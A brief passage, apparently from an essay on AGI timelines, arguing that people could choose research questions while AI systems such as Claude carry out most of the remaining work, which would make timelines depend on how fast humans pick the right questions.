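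The objection is harder to answer if the missing ability is one that the research itself requires, such as choosing a question worth years of work. AI systems might then be unable to find the principle by themselves, however many experiments they could run. But people could choose the questions and leave most of the remaining work to AI systems, much as Alpöge chose where to apply his two ideas before Claude overtook him. The wait for AGI would then depend heavily on how long people took to choose the right question, just as the wait in the last row of the table depends heavily on the discovery that AI can't speed up.
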